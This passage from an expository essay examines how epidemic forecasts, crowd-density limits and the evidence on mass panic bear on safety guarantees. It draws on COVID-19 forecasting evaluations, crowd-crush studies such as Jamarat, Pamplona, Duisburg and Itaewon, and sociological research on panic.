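In one simulation, people in a city of 10 million halve transmission when deaths reach 50 per day, with R0 = 3 and k = 2. The formula then gives a plateau of about 71 deaths per day. If more die, people become more careful and infections fall, and if fewer die, they relax and infections rise. Doubling the number of daily deaths at which people halve transmission doubles the plateau, while doubling R0 raises it by only 58 percent. With a fatality rate of 1 percent, 71 deaths correspond to about 7,100 infections a day, so after three months only about 6 percent of the city has caught the disease.

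The number of deaths stays steady only because people keep reacting to it. Nearly everyone could still catch the disease if people stopped reacting, so even three months of steady deaths would not show that the epidemic was under control. People also react late, because deaths come weeks after infection. In the simulations, a longer delay produced larger swings around the plateau.

Weitz and colleagues checked the model against deaths and mobility in 17 American states. Deaths fell more slowly than they had risen, as the model predicts. But in most of these states people began moving around more before deaths had peaked, which the model does not predict. To reproduce this, the researchers had to add fatigue with distancing and lasting precautions such as masks. They offered this version as a proof of concept. It still needs a test on new data, because they added both mechanisms after the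 original model failed to match the data.

Waves of infection are also weak evidence for behavioral feedback, because they can arise without it. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) models an epidemic in a population with births and deaths. In this model, waves occur with or without awareness. Awareness makes them longer and slower to fade, and it lowers the long-run share of infectious people from 5.8 to 1.6 percent.

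### A bound that holds however people react

Ignoring people's reactions to an epidemic biases estimates of both R0 and final size. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models with fixed contacts and models with changing contacts to deaths from the first wave of COVID-19 in 19 American states and the District of Columbia. In all 20 places, the fixed-contact model gave a lower R0 but a larger final size, with median differences of 1.26 for R0 and about 3 percentage points for final size. The fixed-contact model uses one transmission rate to fit both the fast early growth and the slow decline, so the rate is too low at the start and too high later.

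The behavioral models fit better in at least 18 of the 20 places, but these were fits to past data, not forecasts. The researchers also excluded places where deaths stayed high after the peak, where feedback may have mattered most.

Pant and colleagues also prove that, for a given R0, people who react by reducing transmission cannot increase the final size z, the share of the population ever infected. If transmission never exceeds its starting rate, the share who escape infection is at least exp(−R0 z). Then z is at most 1 − exp(−R0 z), so it cannot exceed the solution of the final-size equation. For R0 = 2.5, z is therefore at most 89 percent, however people react, as long as transmission stays at or below its starting rate.

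The bound requires that people never have more contacts than at the start, that immunity lasts, and that a more contagious variant never appears. It also requires the value of R0 from before people reacted, which the fixed-contact fits underestimated. Like the worst-case bound on household demand, this one is too wide for planning, since a hospital could do little with an upper limit of 89 percent of its city falling ill.

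### Forecast intervals at turning points

Forecasts for the next few weeks can be more precise, because behavior usually changes little in that time. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams each week and combined them into an ensemble, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its public statements. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks with the numbers later reported.

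A 95 percent prediction interval should contain the reported number 95 percent of the time. The ensemble's intervals contained it 90 percent of the time, and individual models' intervals contained it between 31 and 93 percent of the time. The ensemble also had 39 percent less error than a baseline that carried the latest weekly number forward. But the baseline's intervals still contained the reported number 88 percent of the time, so good coverage alone does not show that a forecast is informative.

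Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Coverage changed little between these horizons for most models. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because the teams underestimated how far deaths could rise.

The models performed worst when planners most needed them. They predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals covered less than 80 percent of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan the intervals covered at least 95 percent, but only because they were very wide. A planner who prepares for the upper end of a 95 percent interval expects to be underprepared about 2.5 percent of the time. If coverage falls to 80 percent during a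 rise and nearly all the misses are on the high side, the planner will be underprepared almost 20 percent of the time.

Forecasts of cases did worse than forecasts of deaths, which are easier to predict because they follow cases by several weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) found that the 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases less than 50 percent of the time while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. Delta and Omicron were new variants, so behavior was not the only cause of the failures. But only three of the 26 case models assumed that distancing and similar behavior would change during the forecast period.

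The misses also clustered. An average coverage of 90 percent can combine long quiet periods of nearly perfect coverage with a few weeks in which forecasts fail in many states at once, so spreading risk over 50 states helps less than the average suggests. The Hub had asked for unconditional forecasts that allowed for every possible change, but according to Cramer and colleagues, most models relied on assumptions about policy, behavior and the virus, some of them unstated. At best, their intervals were guarantees conditional on those assumptions, which users could not always check.

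### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also be wrong because people believed it. Suppose a city would have 10,000 hospital admissions next month without a published forecast, and that for every 1,000 admissions a published forecast predicts, frightened people take enough precautions to prevent 400. If officials publish a forecast of 10,000, only 6,000 people are admitted. The forecast is self-defeating, although it may have done more good than an accurate one. Afterwards, it is hard to distinguish a bad forecast from a warning that worked. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback, but comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot show how large it was.

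The city could still publish an accurate forecast. If it announces 7,143 admissions, people react by preventing 2,857, and 7,143 remain. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within limits. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react. If each 1,000 forecast admissions prevent 600 instead of 400, the same announcement leads to only 5,714 admissions.

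In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationships policymakers rely on in economic data reflect decisions people made under the policies of the time, so those relationships may change when policy does. Suppose people have always avoided bars once their city reaches 50 deaths a day, and the government counts on them to do so again. If it then introduces virus tests at the door, customers may feel safe and keep coming.

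In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when authorities use it for control. For example, infections might rise and fall with restaurant visits for months. If the government then closes restaurants, friends may meet at home instead, so visits fall but infections do not. Goodhart's law is about the link between an indicator and what it stands for, unlike the Lucas critique, which is about how people's decisions depend on policy.

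Neither holds in every case, and some regularities survive because people have no way or no reason to change them. Drivers, for example, cannot alter the conservation of vehicles, however a highway agency uses it. A regularity may also break at a different time from the policy change. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which presents a forecasting model with behavioral feedback, states that relationships learned earlier no longer hold when a government announces new restrictions. But Goolsbee and Syverson's data suggest that much of the change in behavior in 2020 came before the orders, so an alarm triggered by policy announcements would often have come too late.

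### Modeling the reaction itself

Lucas's remedy was to model the preferences behind people's decisions, which should change less than the decisions do. Epidemiologists can similarly include people's reactions to an epidemic in their models. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) reports that models with behavioral change have fit outbreaks of COVID-19, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease better than models without it. It also notes that most studies in this literature specify and simulate models without estimating them from data.

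Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*. In their model, the share of the population that practices distancing grows when distancing has a higher payoff than ignoring the advice, and the payoffs depend on how many people are infectious. They estimated these payoffs from hospital data for four states in the first year of COVID-19, then forecast infections for the period after the data ended.

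With 120 days of data, the behavioral model had a lower median error in Texas, Arizona and California than a seasonal model without behavior, by 34 to 56 percent over the next 60 days and 31 to 50 percent over the next 90. The seasonal model predicted a rapid decline in these states and missed the resurgence. In Colorado, where seasonality alone produced a second wave, modeling behavior did not clearly improve the forecasts. In California, the behavioral model missed the timing and size of the later winter peak.

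These results support the reply to Lucas in some places, for horizons of two or three months. But the comparison was with a model that people's behavior had already made obsolete, not with the Hub's ensemble. The estimated payoffs were also unstable. With 90 days of data, they suggested that Californians would not keep distancing even at high infection levels, but with 120 days they suggested that Californians would. Either the payoffs changed or the data could not identify them, so they are a poor candidate for the stable preferences that Lucas wanted. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which forecasts from only 25 percent of COVID-19 models with this kind of feedback had been compared with observed data.

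A newer approach uses a language model to predict how people will react. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes four-week forecasts for the autumn of 2020 in which GPT-4o mini supplies the contact patterns. The forecasts use no later hospital data and treat future policy as unknown. But GPT-4o mini's training data includes text written after 2020, which may describe how that autumn went. Ruling this out would require testing the method on an epidemic that began after the model was trained.

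A better model of how people react to an epidemic can narrow a forecast, but a guarantee also needs a limit on how fast that reaction can change, and none of these studies provides one. Health officials can update their estimate of the reaction every week, as the Hub's teams updated their forecasts, but when behavior shifts, the new data arrive after the infections have happened.

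## Crowd density and the prevention of crowd crushes

In a dense enough crowd, people lose the ability to change their behavior that they have in an epidemic, where such changes make forecasts go out of date. Fruin (1984), in *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management*, puts the limit at about seven people per square meter, or one and a half square feet each, which is roughly the area a human body takes up. Beyond that density, nobody can choose where to go, and shoves travel through the crowd from body to body. Fruin, an American engineer, advised the task force on the crush that killed 11 people outside a concert in Cincinnati in 1979.

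A crush is therefore mainly a physical event, whether or not anyone panics. According to Fruin's *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters* (1993), virtually all the victims die of compressive asphyxia, in which pressure keeps the chest from expanding, and very few die from trampling. The forces from individual people add up. In one experiment, three people leaning on a guardrail exerted 792 newtons, and in another, five people exerted 3,430. Steel railings found bent after fatal crushes indicate forces of more than 4,500 newtons, the weight of about 460 kilograms. People at the back keep pushing because they cannot see the front, and when people at the front fall, it looks from behind as if the crowd is moving forward.

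Fruin also describes accidents in which crowd psychology played almost no part. In 1964 an escalator in a Baltimore stadium carried children toward a gate wide enough for only one person. One child died and 60 were injured.

### Density and flow

In 1971 Fruin sorted walkways into six levels of service, which engineers still use.

| Level | People per square meter | People per minute per meter of width |
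|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.31 | up to 23 |
| B | 0.31–0.43 | 23–33 |
| C | 0.43–0.72 | 33–49 |
| D | 0.72–1.08 | 49–66 |
| E | 1.08–2.17 | 66–82 |
| F | over 2.17 | unstable, at most 82 |

As with vehicles, flow rises with density up to a maximum and then falls. The maximum is at the border between E and F, where people walk at about 0.63 meters per second, half their normal speed. If people at a density of five per square meter shuffle along at 0.1 meters per second, the flow is 30 people per minute for each meter of width. If 82 per minute keep arriving, the crowd grows by 52 people per minute for each meter of width, which slows it further.

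A standing crowd can safely be denser than a walking one. According to Fruin, people can stand without touching at five square feet per person (2.2 people per square meter) but cannot avoid contact at three (3.6 per square meter). Below two square feet (5.4 per square meter), dangerous forces may begin to develop. For moving crowds, The Guardian's *Risk of accidents in a moving crowd* (2022) calls densities up to four per square meter safe and places the loss of control at about six. These figures differ partly because body size and clothing vary. A density tolerable for slim people in summer clothes may be dangerous for larger people in coats.

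### The social force model

To predict where a crowd will become dense, engineers simulate it person by person. Many of their programs descend from Helbing and Molnár's *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), which treats walkers as if forces acted on them. The forces stand for motives, such as wanting to keep away from a stranger. Apart from a cap on speed, each person's velocity v changes according to

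dv/dt = (v⁰e − v)/τ + people + walls + attractions + chance.

The first term is the person's own drive. Someone who wants to walk at speed v⁰ in direction e corrects any difference from that velocity within a time τ of about half a second. At the average desired speed of 1.34 meters per second, a person starting from rest has an initial acceleration of 2.7 meters per second squared.

The second term represents repulsion between people. It weakens exponentially with distance, on a scale of 30 centimeters, and reaches farther in the direction the other person is walking, because they need room for their next step. Walls repel people in the same way over a shorter distance. The attraction term represents the pull of friends, street performers or shop windows, which fades as people lose interest. People and objects outside a person's 200-degree field of view have half as much effect. The last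 term accounts for accidents and whims.

Simulated pedestrians walking in opposite directions formed lanes, about four on a walkway ten meters wide, even when the model left out attraction and random variation. At a narrow door, two opposing groups took turns passing through. Real pedestrians do both, and the model reproduced these behaviors without an explicit rule for either.

The 1995 model has no physical contact, so it cannot produce a crush. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek added contact in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000). The force of person j on person i became

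f = {A exp[(r − d)/B] + k·g(r − d)} n + κ·g(r − d)·Δv·t.

Here d is the distance between the two people's centers and r is the sum of their radii. The exponential term again represents their wish to keep apart. The function g is zero until they touch, and then equals r − d, the depth by which they compress each other. The k term is their bodies' resistance to compression, which acts along the line n between them. The κ term is friction, which acts sideways along t and grows with Δv, the speed at which they slide past each other.

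Friction between people in a crowd can be as strong as their effort to move. A person of 80 kilograms who wants to move at 1.5 meters per second pushes with 80 × 1.5/0.5 = 240 newtons. With the model's constants, a neighbor compressed by one centimeter resists with 1,200 newtons. If the two slide past each other at 0.1 meters per second, the friction is also 240 newtons, enough to cancel the push. Pushing harder compresses people more, which increases the friction.

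### Is faster slower?

Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room through a door one meter wide. The room emptied sooner as the speed at which people tried to move rose to about 1.5 meters per second. Above that speed, people wedged themselves into arches across the doorway that repeatedly broke and re-formed, and the evacuation took longer. The researchers had found no suitable data on real escapes to test this "faster-is-slower" effect against, and they noted that it weakens as doors get wider.

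The best experimental support comes from *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks* (Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues, 2015). About 95 volunteers left a room through a door 69 centimeters wide, under instructions to avoid contact, to allow soft contact, or to push gently. More pushing lengthened the average time gap between one person and the next only mildly, but it made long blockages much more common. Among the longer gaps, doubling the length made a gap about 110 times rarer when people avoided contact, but only 18 times rarer when they pushed. The same happened with sheep entering a barn and glass beads leaving a hopper. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) puts the typical delay in competitive human trials at 15 to 20 percent.

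Other results suggest the opposite. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) describes a controlled experiment in which people told to leave forcefully, though without aggression, got out at a significantly higher rate than people told to be patient. Door width may explain part of the conflict. *When slower is faster* (2015) cites a study of aircraft evacuation in which competition slowed people down at doors below a critical width and sped them up at wider ones. Haghani and Ronchi also doubt that "desired speed" can be defined for a person stuck in a queue. Pastor's volunteers showed the faster-is-slower effect even though they approached the door at only 0.4 to 0.7 meters per second, so the model's threshold of 1.5 does not apply to every crowd.

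A safety guarantee should therefore not assume that people will stay calm or that pushing always reduces flow. A wide exit helps whether people stay calm or push.

### The 2006 crush near Mecca

On January 12, 2006, a crush at the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge killed 362 pilgrims, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Pilgrims on the Hajj come to the bridge, in Mina near Mecca, to throw stones at pillars that represent the devil. The site was flat and practically open, and the entrance was 44 meters wide, so arches of people jammed across a doorway could not explain the crush. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* (2007), Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen used video of the crush to measure the pilgrims' positions and speeds.

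The crowd moved smoothly until 11:53, when stop-and-go waves abruptly began and traveled backward through it for more than 20 minutes. The waves started when the flow fell below 0.8 people per second per meter of width, or 48 a minute. At 12:19 the movement changed again. People were now packed so tightly that the crowd threw them about in all directions, a state called crowd turbulence. Some fell, those behind them could not stop, and the fallen became obstacles for others.

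Above a local density of six people per square meter, the local flow dropped to a third or less, so more people arrived than could leave. Even at ten per square meter, the pilgrims kept moving and closing up, whereas drivers in a jam stop and keep a gap. The most crowded spots were about twice as dense as the average, so a limit of three per square meter on average density can still allow six in some places.

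Helbing and colleagues prefer "pressure", the density multiplied by the variance of the velocities, as a warning signal. The accident began about ten minutes after pressure passed 0.02 per second squared, and more than 30 minutes after the flow fell below its critical value. Half an hour is enough to close an entrance. But they found the thresholds by looking back at one disaster. Video from the same spot in 2005, when pressure stayed lower and nobody died, supports the thresholds, but the sample is still small.

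### Oscillations in Pamplona

Filming a dangerous crowd is hard to plan, but one forms at the same hour every July before the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain. More than 5,000 people fill a square about 50 meters long and 20 meters wide. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed this crowd from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*.

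The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square meter, with nine in places. But the crowd moved little until about half an hour before the opening, when density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square meter. Then groups of hundreds of people began to drift together in loops, each taking about 18 seconds. No music or signal set this rhythm, and nobody seemed to be pushing on purpose. Clockwise and counterclockwise loops were equally common.

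The period depends on how much room the crowd has. When stewards split the crowd in two, the halves circled faster. If the period is proportional to the width, as the data suggest, a crowd confined to 10 meters instead of 23 would circle about every 8 seconds. Gu and colleagues explain the motion with a mechanical theory that treats the crowd as a single soft body, held in by walls and driven by friction with the ground. The theory needs no assumptions about what individuals want, which makes it attractive for a safety proof. It may not be the only explanation, because *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) gets similar circling, with a period of about 12 seconds, from a model of individuals trying to keep their balance.

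They also found the oscillations in video from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Germany, at a density of about eight people per square meter. They propose using software to detect the rhythm in ordinary surveillance footage, since it appears while people are still moving less than a body's width and can be detected without tracking individuals.

Detecting these oscillations looks promising as an alarm for dense, uncontrolled motion, but it is a much weaker predictor of deaths. The Pamplona crowd oscillated in all four years, yet Physics Today (2025) reports that the ceremony has never caused a serious injury. Gu and Guiselin, in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, suggest that this is because the ceremony is short and people know what to expect. A crowd can probably also be dense without oscillating. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File*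 pointed to experiments with up to 600 people in a 10-by-10-meter enclosure that showed no oscillations, even though the density reached six people per square meter, well above the threshold.

### A capacity calculation

Safety engineers mostly avoid these uncertainties by keeping crowds below the densities at which the uncertainties arise. The sixth edition of the *Green Guide* (2018), the official British guide to safety at sports grounds, gives the usual figures. A standing area in good condition may hold at most 47 people per 10 square meters. Planners may assume at most 660 people an hour per turnstile. Each meter of exit width lets through 82 people per minute on level ground and 66 on stairs. A crowd should normally be able to leave within eight minutes.

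Applied to a square the size of Pamplona's, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Area: 1,000 square meters × 4.7 = 4,700 people.
2. Entry within one hour: 4,700/660 = 7.1, so eight turnstiles.
3. Exit within eight minutes: one meter of level exit passes 82 × 8 = 656 people, so the square needs 7.2 meters, or 8.9 if the exits are stairs.

The permitted capacity is the lowest of the three results. With only six turnstiles it would be 3,960. With four level exits of 1.8 meters each it is 4,700, but if a fire blocks one of them, only 3,542 people can leave in time. The real festival crowd, up to about 6,000, would exceed the limit. Even the limit is slightly above the density at which Gu and colleagues saw the oscillations begin, so keeping to it does not guarantee that the crowd will stand still.

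As with a traffic queue, a limit on inflow gives a worst-case bound. If at most q people per minute can enter, a space that holds N people now will hold at most N + qt after t minutes. Suppose stewards need three minutes to close entrances with a total width of four meters. They need to assume a faster flow than 82 people per meter of width per minute, a rate that is cautious for an exit because it avoids overestimating the flow, since an eager crowd may well push in faster. If they allow for 120, as many as 1,440 people could enter before the entrances close, so they have to start closing them when the space holds 3,260 people to stay within a limit of 4,700.

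The bound covers only the total, so people can still crowd into one part of the venue. At Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989, police opened a gate to relieve the pressure outside, and the fans who came in went down a tunnel to two pens that were already full. Ninety-seven people died, although there was room in the pens at either side. A venue must therefore set a limit for each enclosure and count the people in it.

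### Inflow limits and the Jamarat Bridge

Venues can meter arrivals much as ramp signals do on a freeway. Fruin describes attendants at Madison Square Garden who let only so many people onto the escalator landings, and a footbridge at the Oakland stadium whose width matches the capacity of the trains at its far end. He adds that the people held back should wait well away from the bottleneck.

The Saudi authorities combined several such measures after 2006. Helbing and colleagues, who advised them, list the main ones: the pillars became long ellipses so that more people could reach them at once, the streets and plaza became one-way, cameras counted pilgrims automatically, and staff could divert people between the ground floor and the ramps. Each registered group also received a time and a route. Timing alone makes a large difference. Three million people spread evenly over 24 hours would be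 125,000 an hour, but in 2006 about two thirds of the pilgrims came within seven hours, which with three million pilgrims would be about 286,000 an hour. The next Hajj had more pilgrims and passed safely, and a much larger bridge followed.

In September 2015, another crush killed at least 769 people by the Saudi count, and more than 2,400 by an Associated Press tally of figures from the victims' home countries. It happened where two columns of pilgrims met at an intersection in Mina on their way to the bridge. The bridge had enough capacity, but this did not limit how many people reached the intersection.

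### Validating evacuation models

When a building is too complicated for hand calculation, designers simulate its evacuation, and the simulation becomes part of the safety case. ISO 20414, an international standard from 2020, describes how to verify that such a program solves its own equations correctly and how to validate its results against real evacuations. The International Maritime Organization's tests for passenger ships are a simple example of verification. In one test, a simulated person who walks at one meter per second must cover a 40-meter corridor in 40 seconds. In another, 100 people leaving a room by a one-meter door must not average more than 1.33 people per second.

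That ceiling is 80 people a minute, almost exactly the *Green Guide*'s rate. The 2000 escape model would apparently fail, because at its best it empties 200 people through such a door in about 120 seconds, or 100 a minute. Haghani and Ronchi point out that real crowds are sometimes even faster, so the test ensures that a model is cautious, not that it is realistic. The test also doesn't check the largest assumption, the number of people in the building, which the program's user chooses.

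### Duisburg, Seoul and Bengaluru

The 2010 Love Parade, a techno festival, was held on July 24 at a former freight yard in Duisburg. Visitors arrived through tunnels from two sides and walked up one main ramp, which was also the way out. For the busiest hour, the organizers planned for 90,000 people to enter and 55,000 to leave. At 82 people per minute per meter of width, that takes more than 29 meters, even without allowing for opposing flows. Fences narrowed the ramp to less than 11 meters at one point. In the afternoon, police formed cordons in both tunnels and across the ramp. The tunnel cordons gave way first, so people poured in while the cordon on the ramp still blocked their way up. Twenty-one people died. The criminal trial ended in 2020 without a verdict, but the court's expert had concluded that the site could not handle the expected number of visitors. A short calculation of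 the required width would have shown this beforehand, without any theory of how festival visitors behave.

On October 29, 2022, Halloween crowds filled Seoul's Itaewon nightlife district, and 159 people died as a result of a crush in a sloping alley 3.2 meters wide at its narrowest. The police investigation reported in January 2023 that density in the alley had reached roughly 8 to 11 people per square meter. The first emergency call warning of a crush came at 6:34 p.m., almost four hours before it happened, so better detection would have added little. The event had no organizer and no crowd plan, and nobody had taken on the job of closing the street or making the alley one-way. South Korea later changed its disaster law to make local governments responsible for crowds at events without an organizer.

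The crush in Bengaluru, India, on June 4, 2025, happened outside a stadium that holds about 35,000 people. The local cricket team had won the national league the night before. According to the state government's report to the Karnataka High Court, the club used social media that morning to invite the public to a celebration that the police had not permitted, and did not mention passes until mid-afternoon. By then far more than 200,000 people were on their way or already there. Eleven people died in crushes at the gates. A commission led by the retired judge John Michael Cunha blamed the club, its event company, the state cricket association and the police. It also found the stadium unsafe for such crowds, partly because its gates open directly onto the sidewalk.

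A limit on the number of people inside the Bengaluru stadium could not protect the people at its gates. To guarantee that crowd density stays below a limit, somebody has to count the people entering a space, have the authority and the means to stop them, and have somewhere safe for the rest to wait. With these in place, the guarantee doesn't require predicting what any individual will do or how many people will come. In Bengaluru, the counting and control would have had to begin several streets away from the stadium, and nobody was counting people there.

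## Mass panic and the evidence that it is rare

A limit on crowd density protects people whether or not they stay calm. Plans for fires and terrorist attacks depend more on behavior, because people have to notice the danger, decide to leave and get out in time. Sociologists have looked since the 1950s for mass panic, in which frightened people abandon each other and fight for the exits, and have found little of it. If most people did react this way, regularities observed on ordinary days would fail in the emergencies that a guarantee has to cover.

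### Definitions of panic

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, defined panic in 1954 as an acute fear reaction in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for others. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) gives the example of parents who abandon their young children to save themselves. He adds that people flee this way only when they have some hope of escape, so miners in a collapsed mine do not panic if they see no way out.

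Under this definition, fear alone is not panic, and neither is running from a falling building, which may be the most sensible thing to do. Quarantelli also leaves the study of financial panics to economists. A depositor who hurries to withdraw her savings may wait her turn in line and have a good reason to withdraw them.

CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations* quotes another definition, which requires contagious behavior, aggressive concern for one's own safety and illogical responses, as well as a shrinking chance of escape. Journalists often use "panic" for any frightened crowd. Some of the dispute about how often people panic comes from these differences in definition.

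### Evidence from four emergencies

After a crush killed 11 people at The Who's 1979 concert in Cincinnati, an Associated Press story that night reported that "panicked fans" had stampeded (Vale, 1979, *Stampede at concert kills 11*). *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (Johnson, 1987) analyzed transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and with police who had been on duty, and concluded that panic did not cause the deaths. According to *Panic* (Clarke, 2002), a review of the research for general readers, about 8,000 people were waiting outside and about 25 fell after the doors opened. People near them formed a human cordon to protect them, but the push from behind was too strong.

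Johnson also studied the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people in May 1977. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits. Clarke reports that when staff told them to leave, most filed calmly toward the two side exits. Some began to scream, push and jump over tables only when smoke and fire entered the room. Clarke thinks panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. A grand jury blamed panic in 1978, but according to US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*, the jury also noted that patrons had stayed in their seats after staff told them to leave, in some cases until it was too late.

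The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center towers, estimated that about 17,400 people were inside when the first plane hit on September 11, 2001. More than 99 percent of those below the impact floors got out. In the North Tower, half of the survivors from the floors well below the impact took more than three minutes to start leaving. The evacuees' calm helped, but so did the low number of people in the buildings. NIST estimated that if both towers had been full, about 14,000 people might have died, because not everyone could have got down the stairs in time.

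Most of the people involved in the London bombings of July 7, 2005, were strangers to each other. John Drury recalls in *20 years since the London bombings* (2025) that he and fellow psychologists Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher gathered accounts of what people on the bombed trains had seen and done. Their analysis covered more than 90 survivors and 56 other witnesses. Selfish behavior was rare and helping was common, even though many survivors thought they might still die.

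The three psychologists argue that people who face the same threat begin to see themselves as one group, which would explain why strangers help each other. They examined the idea further in *Everyone for themselves* (2009), an interview study of 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. Mawson (2005) instead emphasizes existing attachments, arguing that people in danger move toward familiar people and places, even unsafe ones. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that people will often delay their own escape to help someone or find their family.

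### Objections to the evidence

Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to provide statistics on panic. He relies partly on a letter from Quarantelli, who wrote that in nearly 700 field studies he could hardly cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic. If we take this to mean three cases in 700, and treat the studies as a random sample, the true rate is below about 1.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But Quarantelli's own account would lead us to expect panic when a crowd faces an exit that is about to close, which seldom happens in a flood or an earthquake. If only 20 of the 700 studies involved such a situation, and all three cases came from those 20, the rate among them would be 15 percent. His experience is therefore good evidence that panic is rare in disasters generally, but much weaker evidence that it is rare in a burning room with one usable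 door.

Another problem is that most of the evidence comes from survivors' own reports, some collected years later, as *The nature and distribution of affiliative behaviour during exposure to mild threat* (2017) points out. Survivor bias could make selfishness look either more or less common than it was. If pushing others aside helped people escape, for example, interviews with survivors would exaggerate it. The reluctance of people who behaved selfishly to talk about it is probably a more serious bias. If 10 percent of a crowd behaved selfishly and were a quarter as likely as everyone else to agree to an interview, they would make up less than 3 percent of the sample.

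Survivors also describe what other people did, which they have less reason to hide, and Johnson had statements from police officers. Video does not depend on survivors' accounts. *Explaining a collective false alarm* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of footage of 40 passengers who fled an underground train after a phone charger exploded. Helpful acts were more common than antisocial ones, which were rare. This supports the interviews, though the incident was small and the danger brief.

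Surveys can also show how much news reports exaggerate panic. In the 1970s, a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. According to Quarantelli, a systematic survey later found that less than 10 percent of the audience had believed the broadcast, less than 1 percent had done anything in response, and nobody had fled. Because so few people believed the report, though, the survey is weak evidence that people who believe they are in danger stay calm.

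The definition of panic may be too strict. Clarke argues that the people in the Cabaret Room did not panic because they didn't hit each other with chairs or grab each other's hair, but they did scream and push, and many people would call that panic. Ma (2011) prefers to define mass panic as disorderly flight that ends in disaster, whatever people were thinking. Ma argues that the view of crowds as free of panic is not enough to simulate a crowd disaster.

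Ma is right that a simulation has to include pushing, but people can push without ceasing to care about each other. The escape model with "panic" in its title produces blockages from body contact and hurry alone. Calling people's flight panic because it ended in disaster also makes it impossible to ask whether panic caused the disaster. Ma's objection does show that the evidence against panic, strictly defined, cannot support a guarantee that nobody will push.

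### Flight after false alarms

The best evidence that whole crowds sometimes run comes from false alarms. Barr, Drury and Choudhury, in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched a database of news reports for crowds that had fled from supposed attacks. They found 126 incidents in ten years, mostly in shopping centers and transport hubs. Fewer than half of the reports mention competitive behavior such as pushing or trampling. That is less than the word "stampede" suggests, but it does not justify calling such behavior rare. Reporters may also have missed some instances of pushing and exaggerated others.

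People can die when a crowd flees a false alarm. In Turin in June 2017, a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and fled. Three people died as a result, and more than a thousand were injured.

On Black Friday in 2017, crowds fled along Oxford Street in London. Barr and colleagues interviewed 39 people who had been there and built a timeline of 184 actions and observations from the interviews, news articles, videos and social media posts. Britain had already seen five high-profile terrorist attacks that year, and awareness of recent attacks made people quicker to interpret an ambiguous noise as a threat. Many interviewees then inferred danger from other people's fear and ran or hid. Cooperation was sporadic and occurred mainly in the few places where people had come to feel like a group.

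Barr and colleagues conclude that this behavior was closer to the meaningful behavior of people in real emergencies than to uncontrolled panic. Their sample may favor that conclusion somewhat, because the people who had been most frightened may be missing from it. Most interviewees had volunteered, and the researchers screened people's mental health first to avoid distressing vulnerable participants.

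Running can be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. Suppose a shopper thinks a loud bang has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being gunfire, and that a group of people is 30 times as likely to run from gunfire as from a harmless noise. If she sees one group run, her estimate rises to about 3 percent. If a second group runs and she counts it as independent evidence, her estimate rises to 47 percent, which is enough reason to run. But if the second group ran only because the first did, it adds almost no information. After a recent attack, she might start at 1 in 100. Her estimate would then rise to 23 percent after one group ran, and to 90 percent after a second if she counted it as independent.

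Like the bank in the earlier example, she wrongly assumes that people act independently of one another. These flights are clear cases of contagion, though most are probably not panic in Quarantelli's sense. A world model that allows only calm, unconnected shoppers would exclude them, however considerate the people in the crowd were.

### Delay before leaving

In real emergencies, people more often respond too slowly than panic, because they ignore alarms or look for an innocent explanation. Evacuation engineers therefore include this delay in their estimates of evacuation time, along with the time people need to walk to an exit and queue there.

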